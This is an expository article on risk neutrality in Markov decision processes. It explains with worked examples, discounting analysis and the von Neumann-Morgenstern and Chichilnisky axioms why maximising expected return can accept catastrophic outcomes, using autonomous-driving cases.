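# Why maximising expected return can fail when catastrophes are possible

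## Markov decision processes, expected return and risk neutrality

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making when chance partly determines what happens next. The decision-maker, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, is called the agent. Richard Bellman first formulated MDPs in the 1950s, and their use has since spread from operations research to economics, ecology, health care and robotics. They are also the framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In most of this work, the agent's only goal is to maximise its total reward on average.

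An average weights a disaster only by its probability. People have long disputed whether that is enough when the disaster is a death or a bankruptcy. The dispute quickly becomes confused without definitions, because "reward", "value" and "utility" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech but stand for different quantities in the theory.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The state $s$ describes the situation at one step, and the action $a$ is what the agent does there. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that measures how good the step is, negative if the step is bad. The Markov assumption is that the reward and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A car model whose state omits speed would break this assumption, because the chance of stopping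 in time depends on speed.

In *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025), the state is the features of a self-driving car's surroundings at one time frame, and the action is the driving decision. A simulator supplies the transitions. The reward combines four factors: safety, efficiency (from the car's velocity), comfort (from changes in its acceleration) and impact (the braking it forces on traffic behind it). Building such a reward requires putting a collision and a jerky stop on the same numerical scale.

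A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. An agent that follows a policy produces a run, or trajectory, of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return of that run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Discounting is mathematically convenient because it keeps an endless sum finite. It is harder to defend as a statement about what matters, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ a death fifty steps from now has about half a percent of the weight of a death now. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, describe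 discounting as a way of modelling interest on investments and remark that such interest often does not exist for human life.

Because transitions are random, the same policy gives different returns on different runs. The expected return averages over all of them, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy maximises $J$. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) gives this as the goal for an MDP, as do most textbooks.

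### The Bellman equation

Let $V^*(s)$, the value of a state, be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from $s$ onwards. Bellman's equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right\}.$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. The total for a particular action is its Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives conditions, including bounded rewards, under which the equation has exactly one solution and some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

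A model with two states is enough to see the equation at work. It comes from Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*. In the ordinary state the agent can play safe, which pays 0 and changes nothing, or take a risk, which pays 1 but leads with probability 0.01 to a bad state. The bad state pays −10 at every step and has no exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ its value is $-10/(1-0.9) = -100$. If $V$ is the value of the ordinary state and the agent takes the risk there at every step, the equation reads

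$$V = 1 + 0.9\,\bigl(0.99\,V + 0.01 \times (-100)\bigr),$$

which gives $V \approx 0.917$. An agent that always plays safe collects 0. The optimal policy under expected return is therefore to take the risk, every time. Thoppe and colleagues also report a Q-value of 0.826 for the safe action, which can look puzzling beside that 0. It is the value of one safe step followed by a return to the risky policy, $0.9 \times 0.917$.

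### Attitudes to risk and the certainty equivalent

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a guaranteed 5 with a gamble that gives 11 or 0 with equal probability. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of 5.5.

The exact definitions compare a gamble with its own average. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between this gamble and 5.5 for certain, a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 5.5, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. Preferring a certain 5 takes somewhat more than a trace of risk aversion, since the agent then gives up half a unit of average in exchange for certainty. To measure how much more, economists use a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the chooser, and from it compute the certainty equivalent of a gamble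 $X$:

$$CE(X) = u^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u(X)]\bigr).$$

This is the certain amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for instance, the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$, and the certain amount with that utility is $1.66^2 \approx 2.75$. Other utility functions give other answers:

| Utility of a payoff $x$ | Attitude | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice against a certain 5 |
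|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | risk-averse | 2.75 | the certain 5 |
| $x^{0.9}$ | slightly risk-averse | 5.09 | the gamble |
| $x$ | risk-neutral | 5.50 | the gamble |
| $x^2$ | risk-seeking | 7.78 | the gamble |

An agent is risk-averse if its utility function is concave (flattens as payoffs grow), risk-seeking if it is convex (steepens as payoffs grow), and risk-neutral if it is linear.

People are mostly risk-averse when the sums are large. Liu and Koenig give the example of a choice between a 50% chance of $10 million and a certain $4.5 million. Many people take the certain sum, although the gamble's expected value is $500,000 higher. A planning program that maximises expected dollars on their behalf picks the gamble, which leaves them with nothing half the time.

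### Expected value and expected utility

The St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, is the classic demonstration that an expected value can mislead. A player flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on flip $n$, the prize is $2^n$ dollars. Each possible $n$ adds $\frac{1}{2^n} \times 2^n = 1$ dollar to the expected prize, and $n$ has no upper limit, so the expected prize is infinite. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even 25 dollars to play.

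Daniel Bernoulli answered, in a 1738 paper for the academy in St Petersburg, that a player should average the utility of the prizes rather than the prizes themselves, and that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. He took utility to be the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, the expected utility is $\sum_n 2^{-n} \ln 2^n = \ln 4$, so the certainty equivalent of the infinite game is 4 dollars.

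Bernoulli still took an average, but of utility instead of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave axioms from which the rule of maximising expected utility follows. An agent that follows this rule can be strongly averse to risk in money, but it is neutral towards risk in utility by construction. The standard MDP criterion $J(\pi)$ averages the return itself, so it is neutral towards risk in whatever the rewards measure. If they measure minutes saved on a journey, few passengers would accept that neutrality once injuries are also counted in the return. If the return already measured how good or bad each whole run is, no further risk aversion would be needed. Whether a sum of step-by-step rewards can measure that is contested.

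Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, see the key limitation of the risk-neutral approach as its disregard for every feature of the cost distribution except the mean. Two policies with the same average cost rank as equals, even if one spreads its costs evenly and the other concentrates them in one terrible run out of a thousand. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) states that the risk-neutral approach "often underestimates rare, extreme trajectories", which conflates two objections. The first is that a disaster deserves more than proportional weight. This is an objection to the criterion, since an expectation weights each trajectory by exactly its probability and underestimates nothing when the probabilities are correct. The second is that the agent has computed the average from experience in which the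 disaster hardly ever occurred, so the estimate is at fault.

An agent that is risk-neutral about the return can still act cautiously at individual steps. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a risk-neutral agent that moves up and down a line and faces permanent ruin at zero. In one setting, the safe action moves the agent up by 1, while the risky action moves it up by 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise down by 30. The risky action gains 5.1 per step on average, yet the optimal policy takes the safe action at all 30 positions nearest to ruin, because a ruined agent loses all its later gains. This kind of caution follows from the Bellman equation alone, so an observer cannot infer from it whether the agent is risk-averse in the sense of the table above.

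### What makes a state catastrophic

A catastrophic state causes harm that is very large relative to the ordinary rewards and that the agent usually cannot undo. In the two-state example, the bad state is worth −100, a loss ten times as large as what the agent could gain by collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever.

A Markov decision process can represent an irreversible outcome as an absorbing state, which the process never leaves once it has entered. Chen gives death, bankruptcy and exclusion as examples. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly divides a vehicle's loss states into reversible and irreversible ones, and defines a hazardous state as any state with a nonzero probability of leading to a loss. A car that follows too closely at speed is in a hazardous state, even though no loss has occurred yet and in most cases none will.

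How rare a catastrophe is depends less on the state than on the policy, since a car that drives on the wrong side of the road will soon collide with something. Under any sensible policy catastrophes are rare, which makes an average hard to interpret because nearly every run looks fine. The literature uses the word "catastrophe" loosely. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) includes a route-planning task for an autonomous vehicle in which the agent should avoid "rare but severe" travel costs, and it names the largest cost on a high-risk road as the catastrophic feature. The type of cost is random, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Unlike a fatal crash, which is far rarer and irreversible, even the least likely type occurs on one traversal in five, and the agent keeps driving afterwards.

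### Why the expectation became standard, and who objected

Expected return is widely used mainly because it simplifies computation. Expectations are linear, meaning that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. What the agent has collected so far therefore adds the same constant to every option and drops out of the comparison, and a long problem splits into one-step problems that the agent can solve backwards from the end. Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) built a general method on this. Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) added policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a whole policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{200}$ deterministic policies that depend on the state and the step, but working backwards takes only 400 evaluations of a single action.

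With most other utility functions, the best action depends on past winnings as well as on the state, so the problem no longer splits as neatly into one-step problems. For example, the agent with square-root utility prefers a certain 5 to the gamble on 11 when it has nothing. When it already has 100, it takes the gamble, because $\tfrac12\sqrt{111} + \tfrac12\sqrt{100} \approx 10.27$ exceeds $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.25$. According to Sladky, in *Risk Sensitive and Mean Variance Optimality in Markov Decision Processes*, only linear and exponential utility functions are separable in the way that sequential decisions require.

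That is why the first risk-sensitive work on MDPs used the exponential. Twelve years after Howard's book, Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected reward with its certainty equivalent under a constant degree of risk aversion and showed how to optimise it. Reinforcement learning, a younger field, adopted the expectation along with the rest of the framework, and drew the same objection. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a decision criterion and complained that most researchers in the field had not concerned themselves with the alternatives. He proposed minimax, which chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* also criticises the expectation but judges minimax typically too restrictive. In driving,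 for example, some unlucky chain of events could end in a fatal crash on any road, so an agent that considers only the worst case has little reason to prefer one road to another.

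## How an expected-return agent trades a catastrophe against ordinary reward

Under Heger's minimax rule, the agent in the two-state example always plays safe, however unlikely the bad state is, because only the risky action can lead there. An agent that maximises expected return instead weighs the catastrophe's harm, multiplied by its probability, against ordinary reward. If the harm is finite, a large enough reward or a small enough probability will always make the risk acceptable to this agent.

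### The price of a one-step risk

Suppose the agent is in the ordinary state, where a risky action pays $g$ more than the safe one and leads to the catastrophic state with probability $p$. Let $V$ be the value of the ordinary state and $C$ the value of the catastrophic state. If the safe action pays 0, playing safe for one step is worth $\gamma V$, and taking the risk is worth $g + \gamma\,[(1-p)V + pC]$. The agent therefore takes the risk if

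$$g > \gamma \, p \, (V - C).$$

The agent loses $V - C$ if the catastrophe happens, and $\gamma$ appears because the loss starts one step later. With the numbers from Thoppe and colleagues, $V - C$ is about 100.9 and the right-hand side is about 0.908. The reward of 1 is larger, so the agent accepts.

The choice flips at the point where the risky policy is worth exactly as much as always playing safe, which is 0. There the loss is simply $c/(1-\gamma)$, where $c$ is the cost per step in the bad state, and the condition becomes

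$$g > \frac{\gamma \, p \, c}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.9$. A 1% chance of losing 10 at every step for ever thus costs the agent 0.9, and it will run that risk for any reward above this. The example lies close to the edge, as a change in any one number shows when the other three stay fixed:

| Quantity | Value in the example | The agent plays safe if it is |
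|---|---|---|
| Reward for the risky action | 1 | below 0.9 |
| Probability of catastrophe per risky action | 1% | above about 1.11% |
| Cost per step in the bad state | 10 | above about 11.1 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | above about 0.909 |

The last row is the most awkward because a designer might choose between discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 based on computing time, and that choice determines whether the agent ends up in the bad state or stays away from it.

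Probability and harm enter the condition only as a product. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of losing 100 will also accept, for the same reward, a one in 100,000 risk of losing 100,000. The trade works the same way for any finite penalty, whether or not −10 per step is the right number for a particular harm.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) illustrates the same trade with a driving task in which the catastrophe is a crash. A car crosses a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 40, and loses 1 per step. The safe detour takes 26 steps and always gives a return of 14. The direct route takes 8 steps but crosses three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1. A crash carries a penalty of 8 and ends the drive.

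A direct drive without a crash returns 32, which is 18 more than the detour. About 27% of direct drives crash, and a crash lowers the return by roughly 43 compared with arriving, mostly because the car misses the reward of 40 for arriving. The expected loss from crashing is therefore about $0.27 \times 43 \approx 11.6$. This is less than the 18 gained by avoiding the detour, so the direct route has the higher expected return, 20.4 against 14. Löhr and colleagues simulated an agent that planned for expected reward using estimated crash probabilities, and it crashed on 27% of its drives. Their task has no discounting, so the trade does not depend on discounting.

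### How the probability grows with repetition

In the two-state example the agent faces the same choice again after every step it survives. Nothing in the state records how long it has been lucky. If the risk was worth taking the first time, it is worth taking the next time too, and the agent goes on taking it until the catastrophe happens. The probability that this has happened within $n$ risky actions is

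$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance that the catastrophe has happened is 9.6% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500, and it tends to 1. The expected wait is 100 steps. Thoppe and colleagues describe the bad outcome as rare but severe, which is true of a single action, but over a whole run under the optimal policy it is certain. A smaller probability only delays it, so at one in 10,000 the chance reaches 63% after 10,000 steps instead of 100.

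Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, calculated how the risk of a car accident accumulates over fifty years of trips for American motorists of the 1970s. They estimated that about one person-trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. If the trips are independent, the probability of a fatal accident over that time is about 1%, and of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

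Slovic and colleagues gave one group of volunteers the single-trip figures, along with a statement that seat belts were not worth the trouble. Another group received the lifetime figures and a statement that seat belts were worth the trouble. About 10% of the first group expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the second expected to wear them more. Because the groups received different statements as well as different figures, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the figures from that of the statements.

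For an expected-return agent, the two presentations are equivalent. If a seat belt's expected benefit exceeds its inconvenience on one trip, it also does so over 40,000 similar trips combined. Similarly, the agent in the two-state example does not become more careful when it looks further ahead, because its value of 0.917 already covers the whole infinite future, including its certain arrival in the bad state.

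### The returns behind the average

How can a policy that is sure to end in catastrophe have a positive expected return? The answer is in the timing. Suppose the $T$th risky action causes the catastrophe. By then the agent has collected $T$ rewards of 1, which are worth $10\,(1 - 0.9^T)$ after discounting. The bad state then contributes $-100 \times 0.9^T$. The return of the run is therefore

$$G_T = 10 - 110 \times 0.9^T.$$

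| Risky action that causes the catastrophe | Return of the run | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −89.0 | 1.0% |
| 10th | −28.4 | 9.6% |
| 22nd | −0.8 | 19.8% |
| 23rd | 0.3 | 20.6% |
| 50th | 9.4 | 39.5% |
| 69th | 9.9 | 50.0% |
| 100th | 10.0 | 63.4% |

A run's return is negative if the catastrophe comes within the first 22 steps. This happens in about 20% of runs, and their average return is about −32. The other 80% average about 9.1, and the mean over all runs is 0.917. Very few runs have a return near that mean.

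The median run ends in the bad state, where it receives −10 at every step for ever. Its return is still about 9.9, just under the upper limit of 10, so someone who judged the policy by its typical return would think it close to perfect.

### How discounting hides a late disaster

A catastrophe on the 100th action lowers the return by only 0.003, because $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003. At this discount factor, the agent would even accept a certain catastrophe if it were far enough away. For example, an offer of 1 now, then nothing for 43 steps, then the bad state for ever has a return of $1 - 100 \times 0.9^{44} \approx 0.03$. This is slightly better than the 0 from always playing safe, so an expected-return agent with no better option takes it. Risk neutrality doesn't explain this choice, because the offer involves no gamble.

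If rewards are added up without discounting, always taking the risk has a higher expected total than always playing safe over 20 steps, but not over 21. Over 100 steps, the expected total from always taking the risk is about −303. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ also lowers the value of always taking the risk, from 0.917 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to about −15 at 0.95 and about −447 at 0.99.

Whether the agent is wrong to take the risk depends on what the discount factor $\gamma$ stands for. If $\gamma$ is there only to keep an infinite sum finite, the agent accepts a risk of harm because of a mathematical convenience. But $\gamma$ can also describe a fact about the problem. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets it as the probability that the process continues for another step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria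 in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the corresponding identity: if a process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, its expected total reward without discounting equals the usual expected discounted reward.

On this interpretation, a run of the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$ lasts 10 steps on average, and only about 8% of runs reach the bad state before they stop. The agent collects 9.17 on average in the ordinary state and loses 8.26 in the bad one, which again leaves 0.917. The catastrophe is now improbable over a whole run, and its losses enter the expected return undiscounted.

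This interpretation does not fit every problem, however. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that a constant $\gamma$ may be inaccurate if the end of the process depends on states or actions. Driving is such a case, since a trip ends when the car arrives or crashes, and the route affects both. The interpretation can also understate lasting harm, because the −10 per step stops when the process stops. That may suit a robot that needs a tow truck until the end of its shift, but the harm of a death continues after the control program ends.

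Discounting can distort a direct estimate of the risk in the same way. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines a discounted risk, in which entering an error state (a state the agent should avoid) counts for less the later it happens. The discounted risk can never exceed the true probability of reaching an error state, and can be far lower. For the policy that always takes the risk in the two-state example, the true risk is 1 and the discounted risk is about 0.09. Because the learning algorithm is guaranteed to converge with the discounted risk, the paper suggests that the algorithm could learn from it and still use the undiscounted risk to check whether a state's risk exceeds the permitted limit, which requires keeping two estimates for every state.

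### Whether expected return ignores rare catastrophes

A common complaint about expected return is that it leaves out rare disasters. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, write that the expected discounted payoff "ignores low probability catastrophic events". *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, says a little more cautiously that such outcomes "may be overlooked" by objectives based on expectation.

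Expected return includes the catastrophe in exact proportion to its probability, so the complaint, taken literally, is false. If the bad state did not exist, always taking the risk would have an expected return of 10. A 1% chance of the bad state cuts this by more than nine tenths, to 0.917. If the chance rises to 1.2%, the agent stops taking the risk altogether.

In the model of Brázdil and colleagues, failure states are absorbing and give a reward of 0, so an agent that fails loses only the reward it would otherwise have collected. In their small example, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure half the time, while the other gives no reward and ends the process harmlessly. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that maximises expected payoff repeats the first action until it fails, which happens with probability 1, and its expected payoff is about 1.9. Because the reward doesn't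 distinguish failure from the harmless ending, Brázdil and colleagues set a separate limit on the probability of failure and maximise expected payoff within that limit.

Examples of people neglecting rare disasters are easier to find. Slovic and colleagues point out that people value their lives so highly that even a very small chance of being saved by a seat belt should make wearing it worth the trouble in expectation, yet most motorists at the time did not wear one. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards, each with an expected loss of $495. The probabilities ranged from 0.2% to 25%, with proportionally larger losses for rarer hazards. Insuring against each one cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against the rarest hazard, which would have cost them the farm, while 73% insured against the most common one, which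 would have cost them $1,980.

A risk-neutral player would refuse all five policies, because each costs $5 more than its expected benefit. This player neglects the rare hazard no more than the common one, but also sees no difference between a small chance of losing the farm and a larger chance of losing $1,980. Wang and Chapman criticised this disregard for spread.

*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) compares two investments. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. The second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, and so does any random mixture of the two. An investor who cannot afford to lose more than 15 has a good reason to choose the first, but an expected-return agent is indifferent.

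Suppose the two-state example has a third action that always gives a reward of 0.0917 and leaves the agent in the ordinary state. Repeating this action forever gives a return of 0.917 on every run, the same as the risky policy's average return. The agent is therefore indifferent between a small, steady reward and a policy that leads to the bad state with probability 1. If the steady action gives a reward of only 0.09, the agent prefers the risky policy.

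A defender of expected return can answer that the rewards are wrong, since a loss that the investor cannot afford should count for more than its face value. Li and Czarnecki show that correcting the rewards works in their simple case. If the investor also subtracts the square of the amount by which a loss exceeds 15, the loss of 20 counts as 45, and the expected return of the second investment falls from 8 to 0.5. They doubt that this is as easy in driving, where a designer has to balance many conflicting aims. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that such adjustments can turn into "cost function hacking".

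Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in an autonomous car if told that its average behaviour is not to crash. This assurance is almost worthless because it describes a typical trip, and dangerous cars don't crash on a typical trip either. An expected cost would include the crashes, but she could not tell from it whether to fear frequent scratches or an occasional fatal crash.

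Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's costs. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost. If the rewards in the two-state example were sums of money, it would ask the owner of the risk-taking agent for nothing, because the agent makes a profit on average. Yet one run in five ends in a loss, and those losses average 32. An agency that prepared for the worst case would ask for 89. Majumdar and Pavone do not recommend always preparing for the worst case either, because a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

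## The axioms behind maximising an expectation

A passenger who travels by car must accept some chance of a crash, and how large a chance depends on what the trip is worth to her. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions on choices of this kind and proved that anyone who meets all four chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem is the strongest defence of expectations, because none of the conditions involves an average. It also applies to a choice made only once, so it does not rely on good and bad luck cancelling out over many trips.

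### The four axioms

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A route is a lottery over the ways a trip might end. Write $L_1 \succsim L_2$ if the agent finds $L_1$ at least as good as $L_2$, and $L_1 \sim L_2$ if it is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms as follows.

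Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries: $L_1 \succsim L_2$ or $L_2 \succsim L_1$. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes, and another takes 45 minutes but has half the chance of a fatal crash. The agent must prefer one road or be indifferent between them. People sometimes seem to do neither. If the faster road becomes a minute faster, an indifferent person will now prefer it, but someone who could not compare minutes with deaths still can't compare the roads. A self-driving car has to take one of them, so its designer must settle the comparison somehow.

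Transitivity means that if $L_1 \succsim L_2$ and $L_2 \succsim L_3$, then $L_1 \succsim L_3$. If a car's route planner ranked the motorway above the ring road, the ring road above the town centre, and the town centre above the motorway, the car could turn back for a higher-ranked route at every junction and never arrive.

Continuity concerns three lotteries with $L_1 \succsim L_2 \succsim L_3$. For some probability $p$, the agent must find the middle one exactly as good as a mixture of the other two:

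$$L_2 \sim \{L_1, p;\; L_3, 1-p\}.$$

Suppose the three outcomes are arriving on time, arriving ten minutes late and dying in a crash. The axiom then requires that there is some small risk of death at which the agent is indifferent between certainly arriving ten minutes late and taking a trip that carries that risk but otherwise arrives on time.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. For every $L_3$ and every $p$ above 0,

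$$L_1 \succsim L_2 \iff \{L_1, p;\; L_3, 1-p\} \succsim \{L_2, p;\; L_3, 1-p\}.$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that snow has closed the only bridge out of town, in which case the car goes home. That chance should not affect which road the agent prefers beyond the bridge, because the trip home is the same whichever road it planned to take.

### Why the theorem holds

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

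The proof builds $u$ from the agent's choices. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome $x$ in between, continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between $x$ and some lottery over the best and the worst, and $u(x)$ is defined as the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence implies that the agent is also indifferent to replacing $x$ with this lottery wherever $x$ occurs. Replacing every intermediate outcome leaves only the best and the worst, and the overall chance of the best is $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

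Suppose an agent would accept a risk of death of at most one in 10 million to avoid arriving ten minutes late. If arriving on time has utility 1 and death has utility 0, arriving late has utility $1 - 10^{-7}$. The agent can take a route with no risk of death that always makes it late, or a route with a four in 100 million risk of death that otherwise makes it late half the time. The first route's expected utility is $10 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1. The second's is about $9 \times 10^{-8}$ below 1, with $4 \times 10^{-8}$ from the risk of death and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ from the risk of lateness, so the agent takes the second route.

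### Where the fear of disaster goes

On this agent's scale, death is ten million times as bad as a ten-minute delay. For a more timid agent, whose limit is one in a billion, death is a billion times as bad. Both scales already include the agent's aversion to disaster, so a rule that gave the crash extra weight would count that aversion twice.

If returns are utilities in this sense, the complaint about the two-state example no longer holds. Assigning −100 to the bad state means that the agent would accept a 1% chance of ending up there for any reward above 0.9. A designer who finds that reckless has different preferences, which the value of −100 does not represent.

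The defence is strong partly because Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as they remarked, had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking expectations is legitimate. Their theorem does not show that the rewards in any particular program are utilities. A designer who picks one number for a jerky stop and another for a collision has usually not asked anyone which risks they would accept, and it may not be possible to express utility as a sum of step-by-step rewards at all. But a critic who grants that the returns are utilities, and still objects to averaging them, has to reject an axiom. When catastrophes are possible, continuity and independence are the hardest axioms to defend.

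### A cent against a risk of death

Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, retells a case that Kenneth Arrow published in 1971. Someone can choose either nothing or one cent with a small probability of death. Getting a cent is better than getting nothing, and getting nothing is better than dying. Continuity implies that at some probability of death, the cent with the risk is exactly as good as nothing. That probability cannot be zero, because a cent without risk is better than nothing. At any smaller risk, the person should take the cent. Arrow conceded that this may sound outrageous at first.

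Those who object to the continuity axiom can give survival absolute priority. Their agent compares options by the risk of death and considers money or time only if the risks are exactly equal. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so it violates only continuity. It is an extreme rule for driving, because the risks on two roads are practically never exactly equal. A car that followed it would make a three-hour detour to lower the risk of death by one in a trillion, and its passengers' comfort and time would almost never influence its choice.

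The usual reply to Arrow's critics is that people accept such trades every day. Slovic and colleagues give the fatal accident rate as one in 3.5 million trips. Someone in the 1970s who knew this and still drove across town to save two dollars accepted that risk for 200 cents. If the utility of small sums is roughly proportional to their size, the same person should accept a risk of one in 700 million for one cent. A defender of absolute priority can answer that most drivers don't think about death on an ordinary trip, so their driving doesn't show that they weighed the risk against the money. This is plausible for many drivers, but others think about the risk and go anyway, and staying at home also carries some risk.

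### Why an infinite penalty paralyses

A designer might try to express absolute priority by giving a fatal crash a utility of minus infinity. For any action with a crash probability $p$ above zero and an ordinary utility $u$ otherwise, the expected utility is then

$$(1-p)\,u + p \times (-\infty) = -\infty.$$

An infinite penalty, which the designer adds for safety, works in the two-state example, where the safe action carries no risk and scores 0. On a real road, every action carries some risk. A car that stops may be hit from behind, and a parked car may catch fire. All actions therefore score minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer careful driving with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe to reckless driving with a one-in-two risk.

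Some philosophers fix the arithmetic by using number systems that contain infinite quantities of different sizes. If $H$ is such a quantity and a crash has utility $-H$, a risk of one in a billion lowers expected utility by $10^{-9}H$ and a risk of one in a million lowers it by a thousand times as much, so the agent can again tell them apart. But the difference between the two is still infinite, and no saving of time can make up for it. The agent therefore gives avoiding crashes the absolute priority that the designer wanted, but it also takes three-hour detours for small reductions in risk.

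### Chichilnisky's extra term for rare events

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, rejects continuity in Arrow's form without making any penalty infinite. She calls a ranking insensitive to small-probability events if, whenever one option is better than another, there is some probability $\varepsilon$ such that changing the outcomes of both in events less probable than $\varepsilon$ never reverses their order. She proves that expected utility is insensitive if utility is bounded. If all utilities lie between $-K$ and $K$, changing the outcomes in an event of probability $\varepsilon$ moves each option's expected utility by at most $2K\varepsilon$, so the order cannot reverse if $4K\varepsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the two expected utilities. With $K$ at 10 million and a gap of 1, no event rarer than one in 40 million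 can reverse the order, whatever happens in it.

Chichilnisky concludes that expected utility underestimates catastrophes. Her proof shows less than that, because $\varepsilon$ depends on the pair of options. If the gap is a thousandth as large, the threshold is too, so there is no fixed probability below which a crash stops counting. Chichilnisky later showed that insensitivity in her sense is equivalent to Arrow's continuity axiom, so someone who accepts Arrow's verdict about the cent will not see insensitivity as a defect.

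Her own axioms require a ranking that is linear and continuous in the utilities, sensitive to rare events and sensitive to frequent ones. Continuity here has a different meaning from Arrow's: two options count as close only if their utilities are close in practically every circumstance, however improbable. Every ranking that satisfies these axioms has the form

$$W(x) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[u(x)] + (1-\lambda)\,\Phi(u(x)), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

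The extra term $\Phi$ puts all its weight on the infinitely remote tail, so the utilities in any finite collection of circumstances do not affect it. If the circumstances are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their utilities converge to a limit, $\Phi$ equals that limit.

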